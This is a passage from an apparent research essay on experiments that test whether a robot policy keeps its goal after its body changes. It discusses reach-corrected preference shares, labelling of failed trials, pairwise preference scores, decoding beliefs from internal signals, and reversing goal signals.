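So a fall from 84% to 75% would not require a change of goal. Body B's 50% is lower than that, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error with 48 arrivals is about 14 percentage points. If preferences were unchanged, the coaster would have to be more than five times as easy to reach as the cup to produce an even split.

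Unequal reach can also hide a change in the policy's choices. If body A had the same limits as body B, its 40 arrivals at the cup would represent about 80 attempts, and its 8 arrivals at the coaster about 9. The policy would then be choosing the cup in about 90% of attempts, more often than in the old body, even though the cup's raw share of arrivals was unchanged.

### The trials that reach neither target

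One objection is that arrivals are a biased sample. More than half of the trials with each new body reached neither target. If the policy usually heads for the cup and knocks it over, counting only arrivals will make the policy seem to prefer the coaster. The correction for reach helps only if the policy fails in the same proportions as the retrained controller.

Assuming that no arm reaches a target by accident, we can calculate the minimum and maximum number of trials in which the policy aimed at the cup. With the old body, the range is 80 to 85 trials out of 100. With body A it is 40 to 92, which is compatible with no change. With body B it is 24 to 76. Even if every failed trial with body B was an attempt at the cup, the policy aimed there in at least four fewer trials than with the old body, but a difference of four could easily be chance.

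To narrow these ranges, researchers have to record what the robot was trying to do when it failed. Benchmarks have begun to do this. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,700 trials on real robots and labelled each failure, with labels including "motor failure" for handling the right object badly and "reference failure" for handling the wrong object. These two labels and running out of time accounted for more than 90% of failures.

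*ATOM-Bench* also gives matching tasks to a one-armed robot and a two-armed one. Comparing the labels between the two robots would come close to testing a change of body, but the two-armed tasks also require the policy to choose which hand to use for each step, and the policies had trained on both robots.

*Body and Soul* (2026) reports a similar audit of failures by the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1. In 24% of the failures, the robot acted on the wrong thing. For example, it picked up a banana when asked to move a chicken drumstick to the freezer. In another 38%, it tried the right action on the right object but failed physically at a task it had completed in other trials. Both kinds of failure are common, so an experimenter has to count them in the old body too.

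Failure labels need clear rules. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) distinguishes choosing the wrong named target from missing the right one, and counts the first as an error of choice even if the movement went smoothly. Domae and colleagues allow a failure to have both a primary and a secondary cause. If the gripper slips after an otherwise correct plan, the primary cause is execution, but a secondary cause may be that the plan left out how the new fingers make contact.

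A robot's behavior after a mistake can change how we label the failure. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) gives an example of a robot that failed to grasp a black bowl but kept moving its empty gripper towards the plate. An observer who saw only the first half of the movement would say the robot was aiming for the bowl and missed. The second half looks more like a memorized motion, because a policy trying to move the bowl would have had a reason to go back for it.

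Simple measurements of the movement can reveal such differences. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) measured the duration, length and jerkiness of each movement, and how much the gripper opened and closed. In one trial, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and finished the task. The recovery is evidence that the policy was pursuing something to do with the bowl. Higham and colleagues analysed only successful trials, to find out what a success rate doesn't capture. A test of goals would need the same measurements for failed trials, along with the closest distance to each target.

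A failed trial can contain good evidence that the goal is intact. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues left Astra with only the camera on its right wrist, it failed to pick up a corkscrew within the limit. According to its notes, it spent fifteen commands examining and rejecting a quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure before it found the corkscrew.

### Measuring preferences and beliefs

Two targets give only one comparison. In their mazes, Brown and Young used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and ran every agent 100 times with each pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They then gave each object a score $s$ such that the agent picks A over B with probability

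$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

These scores predicted held-out preferences well. Brown and Young never changed the agent's body, but an experimenter could score the same objects with the agent in two different bodies. If the agent reached neither object in more trials after the change, but the scores stayed the same, it would have lost skill but kept its preferences. A simple first version could make one of the four moves unreliable in these mazes and rerun all 276 pairs.

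The scores also make it easy to correct for unequal reach. In the invented example, the cup's score exceeds the coaster's by $\ln(80/15)\approx1.67$ with the old body. Body B's limits lower this difference by $\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx0.59$ to 1.09, which corresponds to the 75% calculated above. The even split corresponds to a difference of zero, so unequal reach leaves a drop of about 1.09 unexplained.

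*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that does not depend on whether the agent reaches the goal. The score is based on how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a given goal to some degree. But a robot with reversed motors that reliably moves away from the cup is also easy to predict from the cup's position. Because the basic measure is never negative, this robot could score highly for the goal of reaching the cup. The paper suggests making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

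None of these measures shows whether the agent has a false belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it navigated grids described in text. They trained a classifier to predict what each square contained from the model's internal signals, and used the predictions to reconstruct the map the model seemed to have. Then they calculated the best move on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. In those cases, the model seems to have pursued the goal sensibly with a faulty map.

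The method is limited by its classifier, which identified only about 70% of squares correctly, so the decoded map contains the classifier's errors as well as the model's. A faulty map will also make some bad moves look right by luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. Arghal and colleagues changed the model's choices only when they altered its internal signals in all layers at once, so the signals the classifier could read may not be the ones that controlled the moves.

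On a robot arm, a similar classifier could look for the position where the policy predicts its fingers will end up. If the forearm is made longer, a miscalibrated policy's prediction should fall short of where the fingers actually go.

Changing a signal gives stronger evidence of its role than reading it does. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built policies that receive the target as a direction and a distance in a learned map of the environment. In a maze, the policies reached the target in 45.8% of trials. With the direction reversed and everything else the same, they reached it in 0.2%. When the task was to push a puck to a target, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%.

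A fall in success could just mean that an unfamiliar input had broken the policy. In the pushing task, however, the robot still touched the puck often, so it had kept at least some of its skill. Recording where the puck went would provide more evidence. If the puck moved away from the target after the reversal, the signal was steering the robot.

Researchers could repeat this test on a robot with a changed body. If reversing the direction still turned the robot round, the goal signal would still be guiding the new body. If it made no difference, the robot would probably be replaying a movement. Swaminathan and colleagues built this signal into their policies, but in most VLAs researchers would first have to find one, as Srivastava and Aqlan did in OpenVLA.

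### What each explanation predicts

With the cup and the coaster apart, the four main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | At first in the new body | After learning the body or correcting the commands | When the targets change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact goal, lost skill | Scattered misses; cup's share unchanged after allowing for reach | Possibly more arrivals; cup's share still unchanged | Attempts follow the cup |
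| Distorted goal | Skilful movement to the coaster; cup's share falls | More arrivals, still often at the coaster | Attempts follow the coaster |
| Miscalibration | Misses the cup by a similar amount in the same direction | Misses shrink and arrivals at the cup recover | Misses move with the cup |
| Memorized motion | Old joint movements, wherever they now lead | No change of plan; corrected commands restore the old path | Same movement as before |

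The first column is seldom enough to tell these failures apart. A memorized motion that happens to end at the coaster looks like a distorted goal until the targets change places. If the new forearm also bends, the misses scatter, and miscalibration can look like lost skill. The misses should shrink once the agent learns the forearm's new length, but the bending will still cause some.

Correcting the commands so that the arm moves as the old one did is a weaker test than letting an adaptive policy learn. If the cup is where it was in training, a memorized path and a plan aimed at the cup will both reach it. The test can distinguish them only if the cup is somewhere the old path does not lead.

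Real policies may combine these patterns. A VLA might follow the cup over short distances but return to a familiar movement when the cup is far away. The experimenter should vary the distance between the targets and report the results for each distance, since an average could hide both patterns.

### Whether learning the new body changes the goal

Another objection is that adaptation may change the goal, as tuning with a reward can. The risk is greatest if the agent learns from reward while the cup is on the coaster, because both goals then earn the same reward. Varying the conditions is not guaranteed to fix this, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed with their corner-seeking mice.

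Practising over an empty table without reward removes the most obvious way a policy could learn a new goal, but not every way. An adaptive policy that changes only its memory is easier to check, because the experimenter can clear the memory and test the policy again. If the weights change, the experimenter should keep a copy of the policy from before the practice and run it in the new body with corrected commands. If only the practised copy prefers the coaster, that preference probably came from the practice.

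The experimenter can also refit the old forearm and repeat the test. The policy may now be miscalibrated for its original arm, so it should first practice again over the empty table. Suppose the cup's share was 84% at the start and fell to 50% with the new forearm. If it returns to 84% with the old one, the earlier practice has not permanently changed what the policy prefers in its old body. If it stays near 50%, that practice may have changed the goal.

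*Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients* (2020) describes a different kind of agent that would provide a useful comparison. It learns the value of moving from one state to the next, and separately learns which action produces that move. When the researchers shuffled the labels on four actions, they could keep the values and retrain only the part that chose actions. An experimenter could give this agent the longer forearm, keep its values fixed and let it relearn only how to move. If its arrivals also shifted towards the coaster, the cause would have to be the new body's reach or the agent's control of it, because the agent's values had not changed.
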